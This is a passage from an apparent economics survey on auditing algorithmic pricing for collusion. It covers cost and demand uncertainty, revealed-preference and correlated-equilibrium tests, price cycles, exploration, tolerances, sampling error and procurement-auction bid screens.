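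## When the analyst does not know the payoffs

Outsiders usually cannot see sellers' costs, and the researchers who studied the Amazon prices could not either. Chambers and colleagues assume costs are known, but the analyst has to estimate both costs and demand, and a modest error in either can turn a fail into a pass.

### How much depends on cost

With logit demand, a firm that raises its price by a small amount gains that amount on each of its current sales. It also loses customers at a rate of $s(1-s)/\mu$, where $s$ is its share of all customers and $\mu$ measures how weakly they respond to prices. It loses its margin $p-c$ on each lost customer. Gain and loss balance when

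$$p-c=\frac{\mu}{1-s}.$$

This is the Nash condition. An analyst who observes $p$ and $s$ and has estimated $\mu$ can solve it for $c$, the cost at which the observed price would be competitive. The table shows this cost for the three-price game, where the true cost is 1. The last column gives the assumed costs at which a record passes if firms can charge only those three prices.

| Price both firms always charge | Share per firm | Cost that makes it competitive | Passes with three prices if cost is |
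|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 47% | 1.00 | at most 1.18 |
| 1.699 (midpoint) | 43% | 1.26 | 1.03 to 1.43 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36% | 1.53 | at least 1.33 |

A higher assumed cost makes undercutting look less attractive, because a firm that undercuts sells more units and pays for each of them. An analyst who assumed a unit cost of 1.26 would therefore mistake the midpoint price for ordinary competition, and at 1.53 she would make the same mistake about the monopoly price. If the firms have only three prices, an error of 3% in the assumed cost is enough to make her mistake the midpoint price for competition.

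Errors about demand have the same effect. Suppose the analyst knows that the cost is 1 and that each firm serves 43% of customers at the midpoint price. If she believes that $\mu$ is 0.40 when it is really 0.25, she will again find the price competitive.

If each firm may have its own cost, almost any pair of constant prices is consistent with competition under the formula for some pair of costs. The prices can be ruled out only if the implied costs are absurd, such as a negative cost. An analyst who estimates costs by subtracting the competitive margin from the price has assumed that the firms compete, which is what the test is meant to determine.

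It is harder to find a cost that explains a record in which prices vary. In the three-price game, the midpoint dominates the Nash price if the cost is above about 1.18, and dominates the monopoly price if the cost is below about 1.33. Every cost meets at least one of these conditions, so no single cost can explain a firm that used both the Nash price and the monopoly price. But a cost that moved between 1 and 1.53 could, so the analyst has to know that costs were stable.

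If payoffs are unrestricted, every record passes, because the firms might earn the same amount whatever they do, and then every incentive inequality reduces to $0\ge 0$. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) make this point about a single decision maker in *Revealed Information*. They add that empirical researchers normally avoid the problem by restricting payoffs to a family with a few unknown parameters.

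### Colluding programs that look competitive

The analyst can treat an unknown cost as such a parameter. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) did this for advertising auctions in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*. To infer what a click was worth to each bidder, they assumed only that bidders had little regret, because bidders who use learning algorithms may not be in a Nash equilibrium. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains, each alternative bid then gives a linear inequality in two unknowns, the bidder's value and its regret. The analyst can pick the value that implies the least regret.

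The same method works for sellers. If a firm sold $x$ units at price $p$ and would have sold $x'$ at $p'$, its gain from switching is

$$(p'x'-px)-c\,(x'-x),$$

which is linear in $c$. An analyst who has only price frequencies can run the linear program from the frequency test at each cost in a plausible range and see whether the record passes at any of them.

Judges are reluctant to rule on what is in a seller's mind, so the same review concludes that a regulator should give firms this benefit of the doubt and accept any costs or private information that would make their conduct competitive. But colluding sellers may benefit too. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, tested whether this happens with ordinary learning programs.

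The researchers simulated the two sellers from Hartline, Long and Zhang's example, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2 and whose competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. The sellers could charge any multiple of 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. Both used a simple form of Q-learning that had no memory of past prices, started with optimistic estimates and tried a random price 1% of the time. The researchers ran the experiment 100 times, for a million rounds each time.

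In most runs the sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1 then earned 0.169 per round instead of the competitive 0.159, and seller 2 earned 0.122 instead of 0.114.

Hartline and colleagues then estimated seller 1's swap regret with an audit that uses the seller's own prices, sales and pricing probabilities. The estimate was about 0.012 per round at the true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor considers only costs near 0.1 but passes if the allowed range extends to 0.3. Regret calculated from the true demand showed a similar pattern, with low regret at a cost of 0.25, so estimation error does not explain the result. In longer runs, regret at the true cost stayed well above zero, while regret at 0.25 vanished apart from the losses caused by trying random prices.

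In the demand model, if seller 2 charges 0.65, then 0.60 is seller 1's most profitable available price for any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31. Likewise, if seller 1 charges 0.60, then 0.65 is seller 2's most profitable available price for any cost between about 0.32 and 0.41. The auditor therefore sees the same prices that two competing sellers with higher costs would have charged.

Hartline and colleagues distinguish this from a seller who deliberately enters a false cost into its program. They count only the honest case as algorithmic collusion, but the prices could be identical in both. They propose investigating the market to narrow the range of reasonable costs. They also suggest that the law could require pricing software from outside suppliers to log the cost it was given. A log would help against programs that reach high prices with the right cost, but if a seller entered a false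 cost, the log would contain that false cost.

### Separating conduct from cost

An analyst who can't observe costs can try to tell competition from collusion by watching how prices react when the market changes. Suppose two firms always charge 1.925 in the logit market. That price fits both competing firms with a cost of 1.53 and a cartel that maximises joint profit with a cost of 1. If a new tax adds 0.10 to the cost of each unit, competing firms would raise their price by about 0.08, whereas the cartel would raise it by only about 0.03.

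Not every change is informative. Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed which changes in demand are, for an industry that sells a single product. Let demand be $Q=Y-bP$, where $Y$ moves the whole curve and $b$ is the number of sales lost when the price rises by 1. Marginal cost is $\beta_0+\beta_1Q$. The industry's price then satisfies

$$P=\beta_0+\Big(\beta_1+\frac{\lambda}{b}\Big)Q,$$

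where $\lambda$ is 0 under perfect competition, 1 for a perfect cartel, and $1/n$ when $n$ firms compete by choosing quantities. If only $Y$ changes, the analyst can estimate the whole bracket but can't tell how much of it comes from rising costs and how much from market power.

For example, let $b=1$. A cartel with a constant marginal cost of 2 and a competitive industry with marginal cost $2+Q$ both follow $P=2+Q$. Both sell 4 units at a price of 6 when $Y=10$, and 6 units at a price of 8 when $Y=14$. Further changes in $Y$ alone would not distinguish them.

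Bresnahan solves this by looking for a change that rotates the demand curve, such as a change in the price of a substitute. Suppose demand becomes $Q=16-2P$. Customers would still buy 4 units at a price of 6, but they now respond more strongly to price changes. The competitive industry still sells 4 units at a price of 6, because its marginal cost at that quantity is still 6. The cartel cuts its price to 5 and sells 6 units, because a price cut now increases sales by more than before.

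Bresnahan's example has straight lines and one product. *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data* (Berry and Haile, 2010) gave the first general version of his idea, which covers markets with many products and assumes no formula for demand. The published version (Berry and Haile, 2014) also allows for cost shocks that the analyst can't observe, and shows when firms' marginal costs can be inferred from market data.

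These methods need an instrument, which is an outside variable that changes firms' margins but is unrelated to their hidden costs. *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) explains that analysts need instruments because they don't observe firms' true margins, which they could otherwise simply compare with the margins each theory predicts. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* (2025) builds its instruments from product characteristics. One set uses only the firm's own products, and the other adds its suspected partners' products. How useful each set is depends on whether the firms compete or collude, so comparing the two gives evidence about their conduct.

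A regulator who has only price frequencies can still compare how far prices moved after a tax, but only if each firm reports one set of frequencies for the months before the tax and another for the months after. She also needs a definite theory of what colluding firms would do, because pricing programs that merely settled into charging the midpoint might not respond to a tax as either a competitor or a perfect cartel would.

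### Tests without a demand formula

Some tests don't require estimating demand. They check whether *any* reasonable costs and demand could explain what the firms did in several periods. *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2013) provides one for firms that sell the same product and compete by choosing quantities. The analyst sees the market price and each firm's output. Demand can change in any way between periods, but each firm's cost function must stay the same, and its marginal cost must never fall as output rises.

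The test relies on all firms in a market facing the same demand curve. In equilibrium, a firm's margin equals its output times the slope of that curve, so a firm that produces half as much as its rival has half the margin. Suppose that in one month the price is 10, firm 1 makes 50 units and firm 2 makes 100. Firm 2's margin must be below 10, because its marginal cost is positive. Firm 1's margin is therefore below 5, and its marginal cost is above 5. In another month the price is 4 and firm 1 makes 60 units. Its marginal cost should be at least as high as before, which puts it above the price. These two months are therefore inconsistent with this kind of competition, whatever the demand curves.

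In general, the test is a linear program. If the record passes, the solution also gives possible costs for each firm. Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to crude oil to check that it could reject real data. They also developed versions that let costs change between periods.

For firms that set prices, *A nonparametric analysis of multi-product oligopolies* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2014) needs more assumptions. It assumes that each firm sells one product, and that a firm's customers become more sensitive to its price when it charges more and less sensitive when its rivals charge more. It also assumes that changes in demand shift customers' price sensitivity in the same direction at every firm.

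These assumptions rule out a simple pattern. Suppose firm 1 raises its price and sells less while firm 2 cuts its price and sells more. Firm 1's marginal cost can't have risen, so its percentage margin has grown, and its customers must have become less price-sensitive. Firm 2's percentage margin has shrunk, so its customers must have become more price-sensitive. But the assumptions don't allow demand to shift in opposite directions at the two firms. A rise in firm 1's own cost would explain the pattern, but the basic test excludes changes that affect only one firm. Carvajal and colleagues therefore treat a rejection as evidence that the firms are interacting in a more complicated and possibly collusive way, and they say that the firms need not be colluding.

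*An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023) bases its test on variation across many markets. In its example, two firms decide whether to enter each market, and the researcher knows how often neither, one or both entered under each set of conditions. The test assumes that better conditions encourage a firm to enter and that a rival's entry discourages it. Firms' profits may otherwise differ between markets in ways the researcher can't see, as long as the distribution of these differences doesn't depend on the conditions.

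The example compares a baseline with two separate improvements, A and B, in firm 2's conditions. The figures are shares of markets, in twelfths.

| | Neither enters | Only firm 2 | Only firm 1 | Both enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Improvement A** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Improvement B** | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Lazzati and colleagues show that a mixture of seven types of market can produce all three rows, so the record passes. A standard formula that adds the effects of the two improvements can't explain the record. Both firms enter more often under A than under B, which suggests that A helps firm 2 more. But markets with no entrant are rarer under B, which suggests the opposite. An analyst who relied on the formula would wrongly conclude that the firms weren't in equilibrium.

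If she saw only each firm's separate frequencies, she wouldn't notice the conflict, because firm 1 enters half of all markets in every row and firm 2 goes from entering 5/12 of them to 8/12 under either improvement.

### When firms know more about demand

So far, every firm has known its payoffs and only the analyst has been uncertain. Firms often know details of current demand that the analyst sees only on average. Suppose 80% of days are busy and 20% are quiet. Suppose also that, in the discount game, a firm that charges High earns 1.25 more than its payoff in the table on busy days and 5 less on quiet days. Averaged over all days, the payoffs equal those in the table.

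High is now the best price on every busy day, whatever the rival does, and Low is best on every quiet day. Two competing firms that can tell the days apart will both charge High 80% of the time. An analyst who uses average payoffs will reject this record, because the limit on how often two firms with equal frequencies can charge High is two thirds. If she had joint records, she would find an apparent swap regret of 1 per day at each firm, even though both firms charged their best price every day.

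*Bayes correlated equilibrium* extends correlated equilibrium to such cases. Let $\theta$ be the state of demand, $\mu_0(\theta)$ the share of days on which it occurs, and $\pi(a,\theta)$ the joint frequency of prices and states. The frequencies must add up correctly,

$$\sum_a\pi(a,\theta)=\mu_0(\theta),$$

and no firm may gain by replacing a price it was told to charge:

$$\sum_{a_{-i},\,\theta}\pi(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\ge 0 .$$

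As with ordinary correlated equilibrium, these are exactly the outcomes that independent, optimising players could reach with some additional information. Bergemann and Morris proved this result, and *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) relies on it. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know which forecasts or sales data each firm had.

The frequency test still works when demand varies, if the analyst knows how often each demand state occurred and what the firms would earn in it. She can treat demand as an extra player whose payoff is always zero and whose "price frequencies" are the shares of busy and quiet days. The extra player has no incentive to deviate, so the theorem of Chambers and colleagues applies unchanged.

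In the example, two firms that charge High equally often now pass if they do so between about 24% and 85% of the time, compared with 33% to 67% before. The outside observer can enforce the upper limit by advising each firm to charge Low whenever it would have charged High. She collects 4 for each High price and pays the firms a total of 8.5 on every busy day. If each firm charges High with frequency $x$, she earns $8x-6.8$ on average, which is positive only when $x$ is above 0.85, so firms that always charge High still fail.

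Doval and Eilat characterise which records of this kind fit a single decision maker. Suppose a shop earns 1 more from High than from Low on busy days and 1 less on quiet days. It should charge High only when it thinks the day is at least 50% likely to be busy. If it charges High on 60% of days, at least 30% of all days must be busy. It charges Low on the other 40%, so at least 20% of all days must be quiet. The record is therefore consistent with any share of busy days between 30% and 80%.

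Their general condition has the same logic. If $\nu(a)$ is the frequency of action $a$, then for every state

$$\sum_a \nu(a)\,\underline{\mu}_a(\theta)\ \le\ \mu_0(\theta),$$

where $\underline{\mu}_a(\theta)$ is the lowest probability of state $\theta$ at which $a$ can still be the best action. A second set of inequalities compares how much better one action is than another on average with the most that the observed choices allow. Doval and colleagues later gave an explicit list of inequalities that settles the question when there are at most three states. With more states, the same inequalities can still rule a record out, but a record that satisfies them may violate others. Most of their results concern one decision maker, although they also cover some simple games.

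A test that allows for the firms having any information makes fewer wrongful rejections but accepts more records. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) illustrates this trade-off in a game where two firms decide whether to enter a market. The more the analyst assumes the firms know, the smaller the range of payoffs that fits the data, but this smaller range is only as reliable as the assumption.

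### Payoffs other than today's profit

Even if the analyst estimates today's profit perfectly, the firm may be trying to maximise something else. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* calls the standard theory of regret *stateless*, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff. A shop with limited stock doesn't fit this description, because it can't sell the same unit both today and tomorrow.

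In the logit market, suppose each unit costs 1 to replace, but a firm that sells a unit today gives up a profit of 0.26 from selling it later. The full cost of selling today is then 1.26, and at that cost the midpoint price is competitive. A test based on today's profit would reject two firms that were only managing scarce stock.

Future demand has the opposite effect. If every sale today brings in repeat business worth 0.25, the effective cost is 0.75 and the competitive price falls to about 1.24. Two firms that kept their prices at 1.473 would then be charging well above the competitive price, but they would still pass a test based on current profit. A seller with a growth target behaves similarly, because it values a sale at more than the margin it earns. An analyst who doesn't know about the target may mistake the seller's low prices for errors.

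A firm's objective can also depend on who owns it. *Testing Firm Conduct* lists common ownership and nonprofit conduct among the standard alternatives that researchers test. If the same investors own both firms in the discount game, each manager may also care about the rival's profit. A firm that undercuts a rival at High gains 1, and the rival loses 2. A manager who gives the rival's profit at least half the weight of the firm's own will therefore keep the High price without any agreement or threat of punishment.

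An authority could ask a firm what objective it has given its pricing program, just as it could ask for the firm's cost. If the firm manages stock, a single table of payoffs won't describe that objective, because the effective cost of a sale rises as the stock runs down. A spare unit is worth little when the warehouse is full and a lot when only a few are left.

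## When play changes over time

A firm's prices can change even when its payoffs don't. Price frequencies leave out the order of the prices, so 500 days at High followed by 500 days at Low gives the same frequencies as alternating between them daily.

This doesn't make firms fail the test when they move from one correlated equilibrium of a fixed game to another, as the two firms did when the warehouse flooded. Compatible frequencies form a convex set, so if each month's frequencies are compatible, the whole year's are too. But the year's frequencies can also pass when every month's would fail on their own.

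### Collusion and price wars in one record

Suppose both firms in the discount game charge High for 500 days, until their understanding collapses, and then both charge Low for 500 days in a price war. Neither phase is an equilibrium, but the combined record passes the test because each firm charged High half the time.

If the firms spend a share $h$ of all periods at High-High and the rest at Low-Low, each charges High with frequency $h$. The test accepts equal frequencies from 1/3 to 2/3, so it misses any collusive phase that takes up between one third and two thirds of the periods. In that range, each firm averages $3+3h$, which is at most 5, no more than it would earn if both chose prices by coin toss. An authority may still care about the collusive phase, because the customers who paid the High price may not be the ones who shopped during the price war.

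Firms do better if they avoid the price war. Suppose they both charge High for a third of the record and take turns discounting for the rest. High-High, High-Low and Low-High then each occur a third of the time. These are the joint frequencies of the three-way draw, so each firm averages 17/3 and has no swap regret. Even an auditor with the joint frequencies would pass this record. Each firm could have gained 1 by switching to Low on any day of the High-High phase, but if it had always replaced High with Low, it would have lost as much on the days when its rival was discounting. The auditor needs the dates to see that the missed gains came in one continuous stretch.

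In the three-price game, pooling periods can't hide a departure from the Nash price. A record is compatible only if both firms charge that price in every period, so a single period at another price makes it incompatible, whatever the firms do later.

Average prices would hide much more than frequencies do. If a firm charges a price above the Nash level half the time and a price equally far below that level the other half, its average price is the Nash price, even though it never charges that price. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, similarly criticizes simulation studies for often reporting average prices and profits, which hide distinct prices, cycles and collusive regimes.

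### Price cycles

Learning programs can alternate between high and low prices without any agreement to break down. Banchio and Mantegazza, who described this as spontaneous coupling, also worked out how much time the programs spend cooperating. In their game, two players each have two dollars and can put them into a pool, which grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2 and then pays out equally to both. Each player always earns more by keeping its money. If two identical Q-learning programs explore at rate $r$ and start from the same suitable estimates, their formula for the share of time in which both prefer to cooperate simplifies to

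$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2(1-r)}\sqrt{1-\frac{r\,g\,(1-r/2)}{g-1}} .$$

With $g=1.3$, the programs cooperate about 93% of the time when their exploration rate is 10%, and 79% of the time when it is 20%. The cooperative phases disappear when the exploration rate is above about 27%. The formula describes an idealised limit of many tiny updates, but it closely matched the simulations. The frequency test rejects all these cycles because cooperation is a dominated action in this game.

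Another kind of cycle appears when firms take turns setting prices. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, found that Q-learning programs in such a market settled on collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly settled into asymmetric cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level.

For example, suppose two firms with no costs sell identical goods at whole-dollar prices up to 6. Firm 1 charges 6, firm 2 undercuts it with 5, firm 1 replies with 4, and so on until firm 2 charges 1 and firm 1 goes back to 6. Firm 1 charges 6, 4 and 2 for a third of the time each, and firm 2 does the same with 5, 3 and 1. Customers pay 2.67 on average. The test rejects this record because it accepts only prices of 1 and 2 in this market.

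A rejection doesn't prove that the firms were making mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites Maskin and Tirole's result that undercutting cycles can be best responses. When firms take turns, each knows that its rival can't react until the rival's next turn, so it faces a different problem from a firm in the stage game, where everyone chooses at once. Both of Klein's programs reduced their exploration on the same schedule, so the same paper suggests that independent firms would probably produce less regular cycles than his. The cycles in its own simulations were noisy.

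Commercial pricing tools can be designed to create price cycles. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies online sellers and finds that those who adopted automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, while market prices fell by about 10%. The tools' suppliers then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise prices to try to get competitors to raise theirs, and the study finds these effective. An auditor who pooled a year of prices would see a wide spread but not the repeated climbs.

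Prices that keep moving can still have stable frequencies. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) examines programs that have finished learning and finds the loop of prices they end up in. Each loop has a single long-run distribution, so a long enough record of that loop gives a definite answer. Programs that never stop exploring and learning don't give such an answer because, as *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out, their play doesn't settle permanently on any set of strategies.

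### Firms that change prices at different times

Some of these cycles depend on the firms changing their prices at the same time. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated the logit duopoly with firms that revise their prices at random times and varied how often the revisions coincided. Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices reached high prices when they always revised together and nearly competitive prices when they never did.

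Spontaneous coupling raises prices only if both programs give up the low price at about the same time. A program that raises its price alone earns little and lowers it again. To check this, Conjeaud and colleagues let two programs choose between a high and a low price, ran them for 100,000 joint revisions and then made the timing of revisions independent. Before the change, the share of each price combination over a moving 300-step window clearly showed the alternating phases. Afterwards, the programs failed to return to the high price together and charged the low price most of the time.

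Programs given their rival's current price kept prices high regardless of when each program made its revisions, but those given only the rival's average price since their own last revision did so only when the revisions coincided.

Governments sometimes impose common timing. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues cite several studies that link the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. They contrast it with Germany, which published petrol prices without requiring stations to change them simultaneously. Since April 2026, however, German stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can still cut them at other times. The federal cartel office has recorded many departures from the rule, according to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen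 12-Uhr-Regel*.

When firms change prices at different times, an auditor must also decide what counts as a period. A shop that charges High for 23 hours a day and Low for one hour has charged High 96% of the time, but a list of its price changes contains as many Highs as Lows. If demand is steady, profit depends on how long each price lasted, so the auditor should measure price frequencies as shares of time.

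### Exploration

A program that has found the Nash price may keep trying other prices in case the market has changed. If it picks one of the three prices in the three-price game at random with probability $r$, and otherwise charges the Nash price, it will charge the midpoint price in $r/3$ of periods and the monopoly price in another $r/3$. Neither price is ever charged in a correlated equilibrium, so two competitive programs that explore 1% of the time fail the exact test.

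Against a rival at the Nash price, the midpoint earns 0.0375 less than the Nash price and the monopoly price earns 0.1049 less. Exploration therefore costs

$$\frac r3\,(0.0375+0.1049)\approx 0.0475\,r$$

per period. The rival benefits, since it sells more whenever the explorer charges too much. At $r=12.5\%$, the explorer's profit falls from 0.223 to 0.217 and the rival's rises to 0.233.

An authority can't assume that firms will keep exploration low. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) lets two firms choose how much their Q-learning programs explore. In its simulations of the logit duopoly, firms that set their exploration rates out of self-interest tend to explore more than would maximise their joint profit. A program that explores more learns sooner that a low price is profitable, and can exploit a slower rival that is still charging the high price. Conjeaud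 also proves that both firms end up earning more than the Nash profit in every equilibrium of the game in which they choose their exploration rates.

Heavy exploration can itself raise prices. If both firms in the three-price game chose prices purely at random, their collusion index would be about 0.45, because two of the three prices are above the Nash price. Conjeaud and colleagues found the same effect with their memoryless programs. As exploration increased, the index first fell, because the programs learned less collusive behaviour, and then rose again, because they charged so many random high prices.

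### A test with a tolerance

The obvious remedy is to let each firm miss a small gain. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, price frequencies pass if some joint frequencies $q$ fit the records and leave every firm with a swap regret of at most $\varepsilon$. The test is still a linear program. It needs one extra unknown, $w_i(a_i)\ge 0$, for the gain that firm $i$ missed at each price:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}q(a_i,a_{-i})\big[u_i(a_i',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\le w_i(a_i),\qquad \sum_{a_i}w_i(a_i)\le\varepsilon .$$

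In the discount game, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ lets two firms with equal frequencies charge High up to $(2+\varepsilon)/3$ of the time.

In the three-price game, exploring at a rate of 12.5% costs a firm about 0.0059 per period. This is also the most a firm can gain by undercutting when both firms always charge the midpoint. If an analyst sets the tolerance at this cost, two firms that always charge the midpoint will therefore pass the test, even though their collusion index is about 0.7.

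An auditor who uses the frequency test can set a lower tolerance, because the test assumes the joint record most favorable to the firms. For two firms that explore at rate $r$, their high prices often coincide in that record, and each has a regret of about $0.024r$, half its true loss. A tolerance of 0.003 is therefore enough for firms that explore at a rate of 12.5%, and it still rejects the midpoint. At a rate of about 25%, a tolerance high enough for the explorers would also pass the midpoint. An auditor who measures regret from joint records can't use the lower tolerance, because she sees the explorers' full losses.

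A finer price grid also helps. If firms can charge any price between the Nash and monopoly levels, a firm gains at most 0.017 by deviating from the midpoint, while uniform exploration over that range at rate $r$ costs about $0.042r$. The midpoint would therefore pass only under a tolerance meant for 40% exploration. But the tolerance for 12.5% exploration, about 0.0053, would still pass two firms that always charge 1.60, with an index of 0.43. Near the Nash price, the gain from undercutting grows with the square of the price increase, while the firms' extra profit grows roughly in proportion to the increase. Cutting the tolerance to a quarter therefore only halves the largest price increase that passes.

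Part of the difficulty comes from reducing the whole record to one number. Explorers at 12.5% charge the Nash price 92% of the time, and firms colluding at the midpoint never charge it, so their price frequencies are easy to tell apart. The analyst could instead measure the share of periods she would have to change to make a record compatible, which is 8% for the explorers and 100% for the colluding firms.

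This works less well for programs that don't explore uniformly. The soft actor-critic programs that Frick studied draw from a continuous range of prices and learn how much randomness to keep in each situation, keeping more where their profit estimates are less certain. Such a program might almost never charge exactly the Nash price, even if it always stayed close. The analyst therefore still needs a tolerance based on lost profit, which will admit some prices above the Nash level.

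### Sampling error

Even firms that play an equilibrium exactly can produce frequencies that don't fit one, because frequencies in a finite record vary by chance. Suppose the firms in the discount game follow the three-way draw, with an independent draw each period. The record passes the exact test of Chambers and colleagues only if High-High occurs no more often than either High-Low or Low-High. The three outcomes are equally likely, so apart from ties the chance of this is one third, and the test rejects the firms about two times out of three, however long the record.

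A tolerance solves this problem if the record is long enough. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, calculate how long that is. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let there be $n$ firms with $k$ prices each. If the firms draw their prices independently each period from a correlated equilibrium, the observed joint frequencies leave every firm with a regret of at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\alpha$, once the number of periods exceeds

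$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\big(k\ln k+\ln n-\ln\alpha\big).$$

The theorem is about joint records, but it also protects the frequency test from false alarms. If the observed joint frequencies are within the tolerance, the price frequencies pass, because the test only requires that a suitable joint record exist, and the actual record is one.

In the discount game, payoffs span 4 units, so a tolerance of 0.2 corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.05$. With a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 4,100 periods. This figure is cautious because it must hold for every game of this size. For the three-way draw, 100 periods would be enough. The tolerance widens the accepted range for equal frequencies from 33–67% to about 27–73%.

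An auditor also wants to catch firms that are not in equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues show that, with joint records, four times as many periods are enough to accept equilibria and reject any play with regret above $\varepsilon$, each with the chosen probability of error. Price frequencies alone cannot give this guarantee, because firms that always match prices can pass no matter how long the auditor watches.

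The required number of periods depends much more on the number of prices than on the number of firms. A firm with $k$ prices has $k^k$ ways to reassign them, and there must be enough periods that none of these reassignments looks too profitable by chance. The required number grows with the logarithm of $k^k$, which is $k\ln k$. Tests for Nash and coarse correlated equilibrium need to check only fixed prices, so their required number of periods grows with $\ln k$.

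Working out an error margin for a particular record is also harder without joint frequencies. For the contract that tests whether $2x+y\le 2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the firms' High frequencies, the standard error of $2x+y$ is 0.026 over 1,000 independent periods of the three-way draw. That figure depends on how often both firms charged High in the same period, which the analyst doesn't know. To be safe, she must assume that their prices moved together as much as possible, which raises the standard error to 0.045.

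These calculations all assume that periods are independent. Learning programs violate that assumption because they base each price on what earlier prices earned. Suppose two firms always charge the same price, High or Low, and each day have a 1% chance of switching together, so that each phase lasts 100 days on average. A record of 1,000 days then gives estimates of the long-run frequencies about as precise as those from ten independent days. The standard error of each firm's High frequency is about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for independent days. Roughly seven in ten such records would pass the exact test, and the others would fail because one phase happened to take up too much of the record.

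Dependence between periods doesn't always make frequencies less reliable. If firms strictly alternate, for example, each charges High exactly half the time over any even number of days. The analyst needs to know which kind of dependence is present, but she can't learn this from price frequencies for the whole record.

### Short and long windows

An authority can recover some of the lost information about the order of prices by asking for separate frequencies for each week, month or quarter. With exact frequencies, splitting a record can only make the test stricter, because a record whose parts all pass must also pass as a whole. In the example with 500 days of collusion and 500 days of price war, almost every monthly record would fail.

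If the windows are too short, though, innocent firms will sometimes fail by chance. Suppose both firms in the discount game toss fair coins every day, which is a Nash equilibrium. They would fail the exact test about a quarter of the time with one-week windows, about 3% of the time (roughly once in 1,000 days) with four-week windows, and almost never with 90-day windows.

Longer windows can miss shorter phases. Consecutive 90-day windows are certain to detect a High-High phase only if it lasts more than 120 days, because a shorter phase may be split across two windows and fill no more than two thirds of either. Starting a new 90-day window every day would detect any phase longer than 60 days, but firms that know the window length can keep each phase shorter than that. If they both charged High every third day and took turns charging High on the other days, every window of a few weeks would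 look much like the three-way draw.

Testing many windows also increases the chance of at least one false alarm, so the authority should require stronger evidence from each. This requires longer windows, but the number of periods in the formula of Babichenko and colleagues grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. In the discount game, an authority that tests 35 windows instead of one needs windows about 1.7 times as long to keep the same overall chance of a false alarm.

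Learning takes so long that the authority may have no settled period to test. Frick's programs trained for 50,000 periods, which he equates to about six years if prices change every hour. At that rate, the roughly one million periods that Q-learning needed would take more than a century. A record of a year or two would show programs that are still learning, and a longer one would mix their early experiments with their later behavior.

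The choice of window also affects how much the authority learns about correlation. Monthly frequencies show whether the firms' prices rose in the same months, and weekly frequencies show whether they rose in the same weeks. If each window is a single pricing period, each firm's frequencies show the price it charged in that period, so the authority has the full joint record.

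## What fuller records can show

An auditor with a full joint record still has to know what each firm would have earned at other prices. In a procurement auction, the rules provide much of this information, because the lowest bidder wins and anyone with all the bids can work out whether a firm would have won with a different bid. No such rule determines a shop's sales, so someone has to charge a different price to find out how much the shop would have sold at that price.

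### Auctions with every bid on record

Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, developed tests of competition for the Japanese auctions in which very few losing bids came just above the winning one. The simplest test checks whether firms should have bid more. Let $D(\rho)$ be the share of auctions that firms would have won if each had raised its own bids by a fraction $\rho$ while its rivals' bids stayed the same. If the firms compete and their costs aren't negative, then

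$$(1+\rho)\,D(\rho)\ \le\ D(0).$$

Raising its bids by 1% must lose a competitive firm at least about 1% of its wins, because otherwise the firm could have earned more revenue from fewer jobs. When there is a gap above the winning bid, a small increase loses almost no wins.

Firms can also fail the test because they should have bid less. In a 2021 manuscript of the paper, Chassang and colleagues analyze the auctions that the city of Tsuchiura held from 2007 to 2009. The average bid had a 22.6% chance of winning, and a 2% lower bid would have had a 66.2% chance. For a firm that bid 5% above its cost, that cut would have increased expected profit by about 70%.

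High costs could explain why firms didn't cut their bids, because extra jobs earn little when margins are thin. But a firm with thin margins also loses little when it raises its bid and misses a job, so high costs make it harder to explain why firms didn't raise their bids. Checking both changes together is therefore stricter than checking either alone. Using only a 0.08% increase, Chassang and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at most 87% of the Tsuchiura bids were competitive. When they add the 2% cut and a tiny cut that would break ties, and assume that firms bid at least 2.5% above cost, the limit falls to 40%.

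The auditor doesn't need to know what the firms knew when they bid. If bidders see the results of past auctions, their errors in judging their chances average out over time. But she must choose which auctions to study using only facts that the bidder knew beforehand. She can look at one firm's bids or one city's auctions, but she can't look only at the auctions a firm won, because the firm would then seem to have been certain of winning. Costs can change from one auction to the next, and firms' private information about costs can be related, which Bajari and Ye's checks don't allow.

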